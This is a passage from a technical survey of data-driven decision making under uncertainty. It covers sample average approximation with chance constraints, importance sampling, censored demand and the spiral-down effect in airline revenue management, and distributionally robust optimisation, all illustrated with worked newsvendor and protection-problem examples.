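The scenario approach gives more conservative solutions as the sample grows. If demand has no upper limit, the largest observed demand keeps rising, so the operator builds ever more capacity even though the requirement is still 99%. SAA avoids this by allowing some failures in the sample. *A Sample Approximation Approach for Optimization with Probabilistic Constraints* (Luedtke and Ahmed, 2007) lets the failure rate allowed in the sample, a, differ from the true limit, r.

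Setting a below r leaves room for sampling error. Suppose there are m possible decisions. By Hoeffding's inequality, a decision with a true failure rate above r has a chance of at most exp(−2n(r − a)²) of failing in no more than a share a of the observations. The union bound then gives a sample size of

n ≥ ln(m/α) / (2(r − a)²),

which ensures with probability at least 1 − α that every decision SAA accepts meets the true limit.

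For 1,000 decisions, a 5% limit on the probability of failure and 95% confidence, allowing failures in 2.5% of the sample requires 7,923 observations. Allowing none requires 194, because the chance that an unacceptable decision never fails in n observations is less than 0.95ⁿ. Much of this difference comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose for rare events. A Chernoff bound reduces 7,923 to about 1,240. The operator still needs more data than under the scenario approach, but gets a cheaper plan.

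Continuous decisions again require a grid, plus a small safety margin, because an arbitrarily small change in the decision can turn success into failure. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) states Luedtke and Ahmed's theorem for this case. An observation counts as a success only if it satisfies the requirement by at least the margin, and the required sample size grows in proportion to the number of dimensions.

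Setting a above r is instead a way to find a lower bound on the cost of a safe plan. The true optimal decision fails with probability at most r, so in a large enough sample it will almost certainly fail in no more than a share a of cases. SAA can then choose that decision, so the SAA cost cannot be higher than the true minimum. With r = 1% and a = 2%, about 15,000 observations give a lower bound with 95% confidence.

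The planner can also solve several smaller sample problems and take the lowest cost found. Luedtke and Ahmed compare two versions of this method for a 1% limit and 99.9% confidence. If the samples allow no failures, the planner needs 82 problems with 250 observations each, or 12,967 problems with 750 observations each. If the sample limit is also 1%, about ten problems are enough, provided each sample is large enough for at least ten expected failures.

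Permitting failures makes the problem harder to solve because the solver must also select which observations may fail, which usually makes the problem non-convex. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) notes that the sample sizes required by theory often make the problem far too large to solve. Its method first generates a list of candidate decisions, then checks them on a large independent sample. With 1,000 candidates and a million fresh draws, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.22 percentage points at 95% confidence, so a candidate that succeeds in 99% of the draws has a true success rate of at least 98.78%. The check can show that a decision is safe, but not that it is nearly as good as the best safe decision.

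In a related method, Campi and Garatti discard some of the scenario approach's sampled constraints to lower the objective value. They can still guarantee a bound on the failure rate, even if a simple greedy rule picks the constraints to drop.

### Importance sampling

A planner with a simulator can reduce the sample size through importance sampling, which draws tail outcomes more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards.

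1. Choose a second distribution under which the harmful outcomes are common. It must be able to produce every outcome that affects the estimate.
2. Draw the sample from this second distribution.
3. Give each draw a weight equal to its probability (or density) under the original distribution divided by that under the second.
4. Use the weighted average in place of the ordinary one and choose the decision that minimises it.

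The weights exactly cancel the distortion on average. An outcome that appears 500 times too often gets a weight of 1/500.

In the protection problem with p = 0.001, one could simulate the disaster in half of all draws. Each disaster then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and each ordinary period a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. About 250 of 500 draws are disasters, and the estimated expected loss is 10 with a standard error of 0.45. With ordinary sampling, the standard error is 14.1 for the same number of draws, and reducing it to 0.45 would take almost 500,000 draws. The SAA solution with the weighted draws would be to decline protection only if 125 or fewer of the 500 draws were disasters, which has a negligible probability.

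For a continuous outcome, a common choice is to shift the original distribution towards the most likely harmful outcome. For example, a standard normal variable exceeds 4 about once in 31,600 draws. Estimating this probability with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 3.2 million ordinary draws. If the draws come from a normal distribution with mean 4 instead, about half exceed 4, and after reweighting, about 450 draws achieve the same accuracy.

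Optimisation adds a difficulty because the harmful outcomes can change with the decision. A second distribution that suits a portfolio of bank shares may rarely produce the losses that matter for a portfolio of oil shares. Deo and Murthy recommend solving a series of problems with increasing sample sizes, starting each from the previous solution and updating the second distribution as the decision changes.

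They also describe a method that stretches ordinary draws outwards, so it does not need a new distribution for every problem. It relies on a similarity found in many distributions, where the worst 1 in 100 outcomes form a similar pattern to the worst 1 in 10,000. For a fixed decision, and under conditions on the tail and the loss, the sample size needed to estimate CVaR then grows more slowly than any power of 1/τ.

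Importance sampling requires a model of the tail, because the weights depend on the original probabilities. If the true probability of the disaster is 0.0001 but the planner uses 0.001 in the weights, the estimated expected loss converges to 10 instead of 1 as the planner makes more draws. The method helps with simulation, but it cannot recover events absent from historical data. A planner with only a historical record would first have to fit a model of the tail, which a later section covers.

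### Scaling the decision instead of the sample

When the permitted failure rate is very low, even the scenario approach needs a very large number of samples. *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Choi, Deo and colleagues, 2026) mentions power grids that aim for a loss-of-load probability of about 1 in 10,000. Its method solves an easier problem with a higher permitted failure rate, then relies on the shape of the tail to make the decision safe enough.

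If demand is exponential, for example, the probability that it exceeds 1.2 times a given capacity is the probability that it exceeds the capacity itself, raised to the power of 1.2. Adding 20% to a capacity that fails in 0.316% of periods therefore cuts the failure rate to 0.1%. The operator can choose a capacity for the 0.316% rate, which takes about a third as many observations as choosing one directly for 0.1%, and then add 20%.

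In general, the method requires the decision to succeed in every sampled outcome after scaling it in the risky direction by a factor that depends on s, a number above 1. For a portfolio, this means that the sampled losses must stay below the permitted loss divided by s. The sample size then grows in proportion to

(1/r) raised to the power 1/sᵏ,

where k describes how quickly the tail thins out. It is 1 for exponential and 2 for normal distributions. For a failure rate of 0.1%, 99% confidence and one decision variable, a standard formula for the scenario approach gives 11,211 samples. With normal outcomes and s = 1.2, the new method needs 1,359. (The standard formula is itself conservative. Campi and Garatti's exact result gives 4,603.)

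The method makes two main assumptions. First, the logarithm of the density must behave like a power of the outcome far out in the tail, which is true of normal, exponential and Weibull distributions but not of power laws. Under a power law with an exponent of 1.5, adding 20% to the capacity reduces the failure rate by only about a quarter, however large the capacity is. Second, the constraint must scale predictably when the decision and the outcome become very large or small together. Choi and colleagues give a procedure for checking this and show that many linear, quadratic and polynomial constraints pass. The planner doesn't need the full distribution, but must know k or estimate it from data.

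The guarantee applies only in the limit as the permitted failure rate approaches zero. At a particular rate, scaling alone can leave the failure rate above the target. For normal demand with mean zero and a target of 0.1%, the method starts from a failure rate of 0.83%. If a capacity with exactly that rate is made 20% larger, it still fails in about 0.2% of periods, twice the target. In practice, the conservative sample-size formula seems to make up for this.

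Choi and colleagues tested the method on a portfolio of 20 assets, the design of a load-bearing column, and a problem with three quadratic constraints that must all hold at once. They used permitted failure rates from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 and ran 100 trials for each setting. The scaled method needed fewer samples and less computing time than the standard approach, and its typical failure rates were below the target. Its decisions were slightly more conservative, and more so for larger s.

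In the third problem, at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the standard formula requires about 1.9 million samples, each of which adds three constraints. The standard approach found no solution in any of the 100 trials, while the scaled method solved all of them, with as few as about 282,000 samples.

### Risk from the sample as well as the outcome

So far, CVaR has measured the risk of a decision already made. But a method that learns from data can also have an unlucky sample. A retailer may order too little after a slow year and then run out of stock in an ordinary week. *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (Besbes and Rieger, 2026) measures CVaR over both the training sample and the future outcome. A retailer who applied the same method independently to thousands of similar products would see this combined risk in the pooled losses.

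They measure regret as the combined CVaR minus the CVaR of the oracle decision, and split it into two parts:

- **The quality of the chosen action**: the CVaR of the chosen action over future outcomes, averaged over samples, minus the oracle's CVaR.
- **The sample-risk premium**: the combined CVaR minus that same average.

Neither part can be negative. Under expected cost the premium is always zero, because the average of the average costs is the overall average. Under CVaR the premium can be positive, as an example with two actions shows.

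The tail share is one half, so CVaR is the average loss over the worse half of cases. The first action always costs 1. The second costs 2 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing. Its worse half consists of equal parts 2 and 0, so both actions have a CVaR of 1 and both are optimal. Now suppose the decision maker chooses the first action if the first past outcome was the costly one, and the second action otherwise. Over samples and future outcomes together, the loss is 2 with probability 3/16, 1 with probability 4/16 and 0 with probability 9/16. The worse half averages

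(3 × 2 + 4 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 8 = 1.25.

The decision maker never chooses a bad action, so the entire regret of 0.25 is premium. Averaging the two CVaRs takes the worse half of each action's losses separately, while the combined measure takes the worse half of all losses together, so the combined measure is always at least as high. The premium therefore differs from the optimizer's curse, which is an error in the estimated loss of a decision.

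Whether the premium matters depends on who bears the losses. A planner who has already seen the sample and makes a single decision faces only the risk of the chosen action, but a company that must choose a method in advance for many products or sites has reason to care about the combined risk.

### How fast the premium shrinks

Besbes and Rieger analyse how the two parts shrink when there is a single best decision and SAA minimises the sample CVaR. Under their conditions, the typical error in the decision is of order 1/√n. The quality part of regret grows with the square of this error, as it usually does near a smooth minimum, so it is of order 1/n.

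The premium depends on the cutoff between ordinary and tail losses. Each decision has its own cutoff, but the combined measure applies a single cutoff to all samples. If losses are spread smoothly around the cutoff, the penalty for a slightly wrong cutoff grows with the square of the error, and the premium is also of order 1/n. If many outcomes lead to exactly the same loss, and that loss is the cutoff and changes with the decision, the penalty grows in proportion to the error. The premium is then of order 1/√n and makes up almost all of the regret as n grows.

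A newsvendor who measures profit is in the second situation, because every demand above the stock level produces the same profit. Suppose a seller buys at 0.50, sells at 1 and gets nothing for leftovers. Demand is uniform between 0 and 1,000, and the seller wants to maximise average profit in the worst 10% of cases. The oracle orders 50 units and earns an average of 12.5 in those cases. With 110 past demands, SAA has a regret of 9.8, of which 2.3 comes from the quality of the orders and 7.5 is premium. With 1,630 past demands, the regret falls to 2.7, of which 95% is premium.

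In Besbes and Rieger's smooth examples, the loss is half the squared difference between the decision and the outcome, and the CVaR level is 95%. They simulated 12,000 training samples for each setting. For exponential outcomes, cut off at a high maximum, the premium's share of regret rose from 74% with 100 observations to 85% with 1,600. For log-normal outcomes, also cut off, it was about 93% throughout. Across all the examples, the share ranged from about 74% to 97%.

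The premium does not dominate in every problem. For squared loss with a gamma distribution and a CVaR level of 80%, the limiting ratio of premium to quality is only 0.23. For log-normal outcomes at the 99% level, the limiting ratio is about 3,900, but the simulations suggest that such limits can be a poor guide in practice. In the log-normal example at the 95% level, the limit is 418, but the ratio was still only 14 with 1,600 observations.

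If several decisions are equally good, the premium may never disappear. SAA can keep choosing different ones depending on the sample, no matter how much data it has, as in the two-action example.

These results favour methods whose decisions vary less from sample to sample, even if they are slightly biased. In the smooth case, regret in large samples is proportional to the decision's squared bias plus (1 + K) times its variance, where K is the limiting ratio of premium to quality for an unbiased method. In the exponential example K is 8.76, so reducing the variance by one unit lowers regret as long as it adds less than 9.76 units of squared bias. A seller could reduce the variance by moving each SAA order part of the way towards a fixed default. Besbes and Rieger leave open how to estimate K reliably from data, and how much such a change would help with a limited sample.

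## When past decisions determine what the data show

SAA needs a record of outcomes that past decisions did not affect, and sales figures often don't meet this requirement. If a shop stocks 15 units and customers want 20, it records 15 sales but not the unmet demand for five more. Statisticians call this observation censored because the shop knows only that demand was at least 15.

### Treating sales as demand

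Take the earlier seller with ten past demands, for whom a unit short costs 9 and a unit left over costs 1. Suppose the stock had been 22 in every period. The four demands above 22 would then appear as sales of 22, and the sorted record would read

12, 15, 17, 18, 20, 21, 22, 22, 22, 22.

SAA picks the ninth smallest figure, which is now 22 instead of 28. On this record, a stock of 22 seems to cost only 2.9 per period, because demand appears to equal the stock in every sold-out period. If demand is uniform between 10 and 40, the true cost is 51, against 13.5 for the oracle.

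No sale can exceed the stock, so a seller who applies SAA to sales can lower the order but never raise it above past levels. Suppose the seller starts at the best stock, 37, and after each round of ten periods applies SAA to the latest ten sales. The new order is the smaller of the current stock and the ninth smallest of the ten demands, so a round of unusually low demand lowers the stock permanently. About one round in 22 leads to a stock of 28 or less, so after 50 rounds there is a 91% chance that the stock is that low. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) shows a similar decline when a seller forecasts demand by exponential smoothing, a weighted average of past sales. It adds that a real manager would step in before the decline went that far.

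A few periods of fully observed demand may not offset many censored ones. In *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026) calculate the exact worst-case regret of treating sales as demand, and find that adding censored observations can increase it. Suppose q is 0.8 and the record contains five fully observed periods and 20 with a lower stock level. SAA orders the 20th smallest of the 25 sales figures. Sales in the 20 low-stock periods cannot exceed that stock level, so the order cannot exceed it either, however high demand was in the other five.

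### Why a longer record does not help

Ordinary sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, but the error from censoring does not. Suppose the seller has always stocked 20 units and has sold out in 40% of periods. The best stock is 20 if customers in those periods wanted exactly 20 units, and 40 if they wanted 40. The sales record is the same in both cases, even if it covers a million periods.

Each unit stocked above 20 costs an extra 1 per period in the first case, and each unit short of 40 costs an extra 3 in the second. A stock of 35 gives a regret of 15 in both cases, and any other stock gives a higher regret in one of them. *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (2024) is about sellers in this position, such as hotels near a large conference, which may never have had enough rooms to observe the full demand. As Kumar and Mouchtaki set it out, the paper's rule balances the two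 regrets in the same way when the record clearly shows that past stock was too low. The seller needs to know the highest possible demand, because the sales record puts no upper limit on it.

### The spiral-down effect

Censoring hides part of demand, but past decisions can also change what customers do. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) studies an airline that sells the same seats at two fares and reserves some for customers who pay the higher fare.

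The standard method for choosing how many seats to reserve is Littlewood's rule, a newsvendor calculation. Reserving one more seat earns the high fare f₁ if enough high-fare customers turn up, while releasing it earns the low fare f₂. The airline should therefore reserve seats up to the quantile 1 − f₂/f₁ of high-fare demand. The rule assumes that this demand does not depend on how many cheap seats are on sale. But many customers who would pay the high fare take a cheap seat if they can get one.

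*The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009) gives an example with 60 seats, fares of 400 and 100, and 50 customers on every flight, all of whom would pay 400 but prefer to pay 100. The airline sets the number of seats reserved for the high fare to the 0.75-quantile of recorded high-fare demand, as SAA would.

1. On the first flight the airline reserves all 60 seats. All 50 customers pay 400, and the airline records a high-fare demand of 50.
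2. It therefore reserves 50 seats on the next flight and releases ten cheap ones. The first ten customers take those, and the other 40 pay 400. The airline now records a demand of 40.
3. After four flights, three of the four recorded demands are 40, so the 0.75-quantile falls to 40. The airline reserves 40 seats and releases 20. It sells 30 seats at the high fare and records a demand of 30.

| Flights | Seats reserved | High-fare sales | Low-fare sales | Revenue per flight |
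|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2–4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 17,000 |
| 5–16 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 14,000 |
| 17–64 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 11,000 |
| 65–256 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 257–1,024 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1,025 onwards | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

Ten seats on the plane always stay empty, so high-fare sales fall ten short of the seats reserved for them, and each estimate is lower than the last reservation. Each stage of the decline lasts about four times as long as the one before, because the lower sales figure has to make up three quarters of an ever longer record before the estimate drops. The long record only slows the decline, and an airline that looked only at its latest flight would reach the same lowest reservation within seven flights.

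Eijken attributes the effect to the combination of a wrong model of customers and repeated updating with data shaped by decisions based on that model. If the airline had applied the rule once and stopped, it would have lost 3,000 per flight instead of 15,000. The example has no sampling error, because demand is the same on every flight, and no censoring, because the airline sees every customer.

Whether the process spirals down depends on demand, fares and the forecasting method.

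- If all customers are flexible, their number is fixed, and the airline uses the empirical distribution, reservations fall to zero when there are fewer customers than seats. With more customers than seats, reservations rise until everyone pays the high fare.
- If the number of flexible customers varies but never reaches capacity, reservations under the same method never increase.
- If the airline fits a normal distribution with a known variance, and high-fare sales on average equal the number of reserved seats, reservations spiral down when f₂/f₁ is above 1/2. In that case Littlewood's rule reserves fewer seats than the estimated average demand, so the next average is lower.
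- With an exponential distribution and the same assumption about sales, the threshold is 1/e, or 37%. The airline reserves ln(f₁/f₂) times the estimated average, and this factor is below 1 when the low fare is more than 37% of the high one.

Eijken considers fare ratios above these thresholds realistic. The losses vary widely, however. In a simulation with a fare ratio of 0.7 and a mix of flexible and inflexible customers, the spiral cost the airline about 7% of its revenue.

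An earlier paper with the same title as the 2006 article, by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), gives an example with a greater loss. A plane has 100 seats, with fares of 1 and 0.7. On average, 50 customers will pay only the low fare, 50 are flexible and 50 want only high-fare tickets, and they arrive in that order. The best policy reserves 95 seats for the high fare. The airline's wrong model, used once without updating, would reserve 70. With updating, the number reserved started at 100 and moved towards the worst possible value in all ten simulated runs. That value cuts expected revenue by about a quarter.

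A single experiment would not solve the airline's problem in Eijken's example. If the airline reserved all 60 seats on flight 1,000, it would again record a demand of 50, but one figure among a thousand would hardly affect the quantile. The airline has to compare sales when it reserves different numbers of seats, which requires a model of how customers choose. Eijken tested an extension of the standard method that allows for customers switching between fares, and found that it reduced the spiral but did not eliminate it.

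### Correcting for sold-out periods

The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which statisticians developed for data such as survival times, is a standard correction for censored demand, in which the stock does not affect what customers want. It treats sales in a sold-out period as a lower bound on demand, so it requires a record of which periods sold out.

1. Give each of the n observations a weight of 1/n and go through them from the smallest to the largest.
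2. A fully observed demand keeps its weight.
3. A censored observation passes its weight on, in equal shares, to all larger observations. If there are none, the weight goes to the highest possible demand.

Kumar and Mouchtaki give an example that, scaled up to whole units, has sales of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, where the periods with sales of 30 and 70 sold out. Each observation starts with a weight of 1/5. The weight on 30 is split equally among 50, 70 and 90, raising each to 4/15. The weight on 70 then moves to 90, raising it to 8/15. With these weights and a critical quantile of 1/2, the seller should stock 90, whereas SAA applied to sales would stock 50.

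Equal shares make sense if the periods in which demand exceeded 30 resemble one another. This fails if the seller stocked more ahead of busy periods. Correcting the data can also go wrong in more complicated problems. *Confidence Intervals for Data-Driven Inventory Policies with Demand Censoring* (Ban, 2015) studies a seller who reorders only when stock falls below a threshold. It shows that correcting the demand data before optimising gives estimates that need not approach the right answer as data accumulate.

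In *Adaptive Data-Driven Inventory Control with Censored Demand Based on Kaplan-Meier Estimator*, Huh, Levi and colleagues (2011) use the Kaplan-Meier estimator to choose each new order from the sales so far. For demand in whole units, they prove that their policies' orders converge to the optimal orders with probability one. But if the seller never varies the stock, the sales data still contain no information about demand above that level. Kumar and Mouchtaki find that the estimator's worst-case regret then stops improving after only tens of observations.

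### Following the slope of the cost

A seller who can change the order each period does not need to estimate the whole demand distribution. A record at one stock level shows whether the stock sells out too often, even though it doesn't show how much more customers wanted. Huh and Rusmevichientong (2009), in *A Nonparametric Asymptotic Analysis of Inventory Planning with Censored Demand*, give a method for a seller who has only this information. It raises the order after a sold-out period by an amount proportional to the shortage cost s, and lowers it after a period with leftovers by an amount proportional to the surplus cost h.

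Suppose a seller raises the order by 4.5 units after selling out and lowers it by 0.5 otherwise. With 28 units in stock and demand uniform between 10 and 40, the seller sells out in 40% of periods, so the order rises by 1.5 on average. The upward and downward moves balance at 37, where the seller sells out in 10% of periods. The steps must shrink over time for the order to settle there.

This works because the average move is proportional to the slope of the true cost curve, and the seller can see which way to move without knowing the size of the unmet demand. Total regret over T periods is of order ln T, the same order as when the seller observes all demand. Besbes and Muharremoglu (2013), in *On Implications of Demand Censoring in the Newsvendor Problem*, conclude that the seller never needs to overstock just to learn if demand is continuous with a density that stays above some minimum.

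### When the seller has to overstock to learn

The slope method can fail if demand comes in whole units. Suppose the seller stocks 15 units and sells out. To decide whether to stock a 16th, the seller needs to know how often demand exceeds 15, but selling out shows only that demand was at least 15.

Besbes and Muharremoglu compare three kinds of record for this case. They assume that at stock levels near the best one, the probability of demand being at or below the stock level is never too close to q. This assumption would make the problem easy without censoring.

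| What the seller sees | Worst-case total regret over T periods |
|---|---|
| Full demand | stays bounded |
| Sales only | grows like ln T |
| Sales, and whether any customer left empty-handed | stays bounded |

A seller who observes only sales must occasionally order more than the best current estimate. The proof uses two demand distributions, one for which the best stock is zero and one for which it is a single unit. A seller who stocks nothing sells nothing under either distribution, and so cannot learn which is true. Each period with one unit in stock provides some evidence, and the chance of a wrong conclusion falls exponentially with the number of such periods. Reducing that chance to about 1/T therefore takes on the order of ln T periods, each of which costs money if the best stock is zero.

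If a shop records whether any customer left empty-handed, it doesn't need trials, because stocking 15 units with this record reveals as much as stocking 16 without it. Besbes and Muharremoglu suggest that shops could post signs asking customers to enquire about missing items, and that online sellers could track clicks on sold-out products. In their simulations, the record made less difference as the units became smaller relative to demand, so it matters for a dealer who sells a few machines a month but hardly at all for one who sells grain by the kilogram.

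Deliberate overstocking also appears in Bayesian models, in which the seller starts with a prior over possible demand distributions. *The Censored Newsvendor and the Optimal Acquisition of Information* shows that when lost sales are unobserved, the best order is larger than the one that minimises expected cost in the current period, because a larger order reveals more about demand and so helps with later orders. However, *On the Hardness of Learning from Censored and Nonstationary Demand* finds that censoring has a negligible effect on regret when demand changes over time.

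### How little exploration is enough

Many sellers cannot adjust their orders every period and must choose an order quantity using an existing record. Kumar and Mouchtaki calculate how much such a seller gains if a few past orders were large enough to reveal all demand. With 50 observations, replacing one censored observation with a fully observed one reduces the worst-case regret of the Kaplan–Meier rule by about 23.5%, and replacing five reduces it by about 61%. The few high orders have such a large effect because the estimator shifts the weight of the sold-out periods onto them.

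In another comparison by Kumar and Mouchtaki, q is 0.8 and the usual stock is 70% of the highest possible demand. Raising the stock to that maximum in five of 100 periods gives about the same guarantee as holding 90% of it in all 100. They also design a rule that chooses at random, with optimised probabilities, among past sales and the lowest and highest possible demand. When five of 50 periods are fully observed, this rule's worst-case regret is about 40% below that of Kaplan–Meier and 5.3% above the lowest that any rule could achieve with all 50 demands fully observed.

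Exploration can even lower costs immediately. The seller who stocks 28 units when demand is uniform between 10 and 40 pays an average of 27 per period. Ordering 40 units would reveal all demand and reduce that average to 15, because leftovers cost much less than shortages.

### When protection hides the danger

So far, the planner's record in the protection problem has included every disaster, whether or not protection was in place. Suppose instead that the record contains only losses, and that protection prevents losses completely. Every protected period then looks like a period without a disaster.

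With c = 5, L = 10,000 and p = 0.001 as before, a planner using SAA buys protection as long as recorded losses are more frequent than 1 in 2,000. Protection prevents new losses, so the recorded frequency falls until the planner stops buying it. Losses then accumulate at the true rate of 1 in 1,000 until the planner buys protection again. The recorded frequency therefore settles at 1 in 2,000, so the planner is unprotected half the time. The average cost per period is 7.5 (2.5 for protection and 5 for losses), compared with 5 for permanent protection. A longer record does not reduce this regret. If the record included disasters even when protection had prevented the loss, the planner would eventually buy protection in every period.

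Going unprotected to learn about the danger is a bad experiment here, because we learn of a disaster only by suffering one. Recording the danger separately from the damage, for example by measuring the water level behind a flood barrier, provides the same information at little cost.

If a planner has never bought protection, the record has a different gap. It includes the losses but not how much of them protection would have prevented. If protection prevents only 40% of each loss, it saves 4 per period on average and is not worth its price of 5. The planner could buy it as an experiment for 5 per period, but would have to wait 1,000 periods on average for a disaster to reveal whether it works.

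## Corrections: robust optimisation, tail models and prior knowledge

SAA can go wrong even when the record is complete, as it did in the protection problem after 500 periods without a disaster. Researchers have proposed many corrections, but a broad class of them brings no improvement in smooth problems with plenty of data. When a rare event is missing from the record, some corrections leave the SAA decision unchanged. The others add an assumption from outside the data, and that assumption determines the decision.

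### When corrections bring no improvement

Lam's theorem covers methods that modify SAA by an adjustable amount and reduce to plain SAA when that amount is zero. One example is regularisation, which penalises some decisions. Lam assumes an i.i.d. sample, a fixed number of decision variables, an expected cost that is smooth around its minimum, and a correction that weakens as the sample grows. The decision must also respond smoothly to the data and to the strength of the correction.

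Under these conditions, SAA's regret in large samples is at least as good as the corrected method's in the sense of second-order stochastic dominance, meaning that the expected value of u(regret) is no higher under SAA for every non-decreasing convex function u. SAA therefore does at least as well on both average regret and average squared regret, which gives large regrets extra weight.

The argument is short when the decision is a single number. Near the minimum, regret is (μ/2) times the squared error in the decision, where μ is the curvature of the cost. Let Z be the error of SAA, which in large samples is roughly normal with mean zero. A weak correction shifts the decision by some amount b and hardly changes the random part of the error, so

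corrected regret ≈ (μ/2) · (Z² + b² + 2bZ).

The first term is SAA's own regret, and the second is never negative. The third averages zero because Z and −Z are equally likely, so it only adds noise.

Suppose μ = 1 and a typical SAA error is 1 in either direction, which gives a regret of 0.5. Shifting the decision up by 0.5 lowers the regret to 0.125 if the error was −1, but raises it to 1.125 if the error was +1. The average regret rises to 0.625, and we cannot tell from the sample which case applies.

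Regularisation can still bring a gain too small to appear in the theorem. Suppose costs are squared, so the best decision is the mean of demand, and both the mean and the standard deviation are 10. With 100 observations, multiplying the sample average by 0.99 lowers the average regret by about 1%. With ten observations, multiplying by 0.9 lowers it by 9%. But if the mean were 100, multiplying by 0.9 would increase the regret nearly elevenfold, so the seller has to know roughly what the mean is.

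The gain can be larger for someone who also worries about an unlucky sample. Besbes and Rieger's 2026 analysis, described earlier, puts extra weight on the variance of the decision. With the weight from their exponential example, the best multiplier for 100 observations would be about 0.91, which would reduce this combined measure of regret by about 9%.

Several problems in the earlier sections break Lam's conditions:

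- **Small samples.** The theorem concerns the limit of large samples. The corrected newsvendor rule of Besbes and Mouchtaki needs fewer observations than SAA in the worst case, but its advantage vanishes as data accumulate.
- **Jumps in cost.** In the pricing problem, the error in the SAA price typically shrinks like n^(−1/3) instead of 1/√n, so the approximation behind the theorem fails.
- **Shifts.** If the future differs from the past, a useful correction must keep its size however large the sample is. This applies to the discount in pricing and the purchase cap in ski rental. In the newsvendor problem, however, Besbes and colleagues find that no correction improves on the order of SAA's regret even under a shift.

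The protection problem has only two options, so there is no smooth cost curve between them. A sample of 500 is also small for an event that happens once in 1,000 periods.

### Preparing for the worst nearby distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the decision with the lowest worst-case expected cost over a set of distributions:

minimise over x the maximum over Q in the set of E_Q[g(x, ξ)],

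where E_Q is the expected value if outcomes follow the distribution Q. If the set contains only the empirical distribution, this is SAA. At the other extreme, the set contains every distribution over a list of possible outcomes, and the planner prepares for the worst outcome on the list. That is classical robust optimisation. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, warn that this can be too conservative because it treats all the listed outcomes alike.

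They trace DRO back to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a newsvendor who knows only the mean and standard deviation of demand. The stock with the lowest worst-case cost is

mean + (standard deviation / 2) · (√(s/h) − √(h/s)),

provided the mean is large enough relative to the spread. For the seller with ten past demands, the mean is 21.8 and the standard deviation 7.5, so the rule stocks 31.8 units. If demand is uniform between 10 and 40, this costs about 18 per period, compared with 27 for the SAA stock of 28.

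The rule does much worse when shortages are very expensive. If s is 999 and h is 1, it stocks 162 units for the same demand, which never exceeds 40. Leftovers cost 137 per period, against 15 for the oracle. Kuhn and colleagues note that very different distributions can share the same mean and variance, so sets of this kind include implausible distributions that ample data would rule out. More recent work therefore mostly uses sets of distributions close to the empirical one. These sets can shrink as the sample grows.

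### Sets that only reweight the record

One popular measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P̂ is the empirical distribution, the KL divergence of Q from P̂ is the sum over all outcomes i of

Q(i) · ln(Q(i)/P̂(i)).

The chi-squared divergence instead adds up P̂(i) · (Q(i)/P̂(i) − 1)². Both divide by P̂(i), so both are infinite if Q gives positive probability to an outcome missing from the sample. Any set with a finite radius therefore contains only reweightings of the observed outcomes.

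When the radius r is small, a KL set adds roughly √(2r · variance) to each decision's average cost, where the variance is that of the decision's costs in the sample. This favours decisions with steadier costs. But if the record contains no disaster, going unprotected costs zero in every period, so its variance and penalty are both zero and the planner still declines protection.

The correction allows for a higher disaster probability only once the disaster has occurred in the data. If it occurs once in 500 periods, a chi-squared set with a radius of 0.0077 (a common choice for 95% confidence) allows a probability of up to 0.59% instead of 0.2%. But SAA already leads to buying protection at 0.2%, so the set changes the decision only when the observed frequency is slightly too low for that, for example after one disaster in 2,001 periods.

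### Sets that can include a missing event

Swapping the two distributions in the KL formula removes the restriction. The divergence becomes the sum of P̂(i) · ln(P̂(i)/Q(i)), and an outcome missing from the sample contributes nothing to it. Kuhn and colleagues call the resulting set a likelihood set, because it consists of the distributions under which the observed data would be sufficiently likely.

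For a record without a disaster, the sum is ln(1/(1 − p)), so a radius of r allows every probability up to

p = 1 − e^(−r).

With r = ln(20)/n, this is exactly the 95% upper bound behind the rule of three.

*From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017) considers methods that choose a decision and predict its expected cost. Under SAA, the probability that the true expected cost exceeds the prediction can stay near one half however large the sample size n is. The paper requires this probability to fall at least as fast as e^(−rn), to first order in the exponent, whatever the true distribution. It proves that, among all methods that meet this requirement, DRO with a likelihood set of radius r gives the lowest predictions.

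In the protection problem, for example, if the disaster has probability p, a clean record of n periods has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This is greater than e^(−rn) for any p below 1 − e^(−r). If p were the true probability, a method that predicted a cost below pL after a clean record would therefore underestimate the expected cost too often. Since this holds for every such p, the prediction must be at least (1 − e^(−r)) · L. The general proof uses Sanov's theorem, which gives the rate at which misleading samples become rarer as n grows.

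This does not contradict Lam, who compares the regret of decisions, not the reliability of cost predictions. The result assumes a finite list of possible outcomes that the planner knows in advance. A planner who keeps r fixed never learns that an event is negligible. With r = 0.006, the set still allows the event a probability of 0.6% after a million periods without it. A radius that shrinks in proportion to 1/n avoids this, but the disappointment rate then no longer falls as n grows.

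Robust SAA, which Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus published in 2018, builds the set from a statistical test, including every distribution that the test would not reject given the data. The choice of test strongly affects the set. The G-test, a standard test based on likelihoods, yields a likelihood set, and a test based on the Kolmogorov distance yields a much wider one in the protection problem.

The table shows these sets applied to 500 periods without a loss. Protection again costs 5 and a disaster costs 10,000. The tests use 95% confidence, and the G-test also uses the usual large-sample approximation.

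| Set of distributions | Highest probability allowed | Worst-case cost without protection |
|---|---|---|
| Same mean and variance as the record | 0 | 0 |
| KL or chi-squared set, any radius | 0 | 0 |
| Distributions that pass the G-test | 0.38% | 38 |
| Likelihood set with r = ln(20)/500 | 0.60% | 60 |
| Kolmogorov distance of at most 1.36/√500 | 6.1% | 608 |

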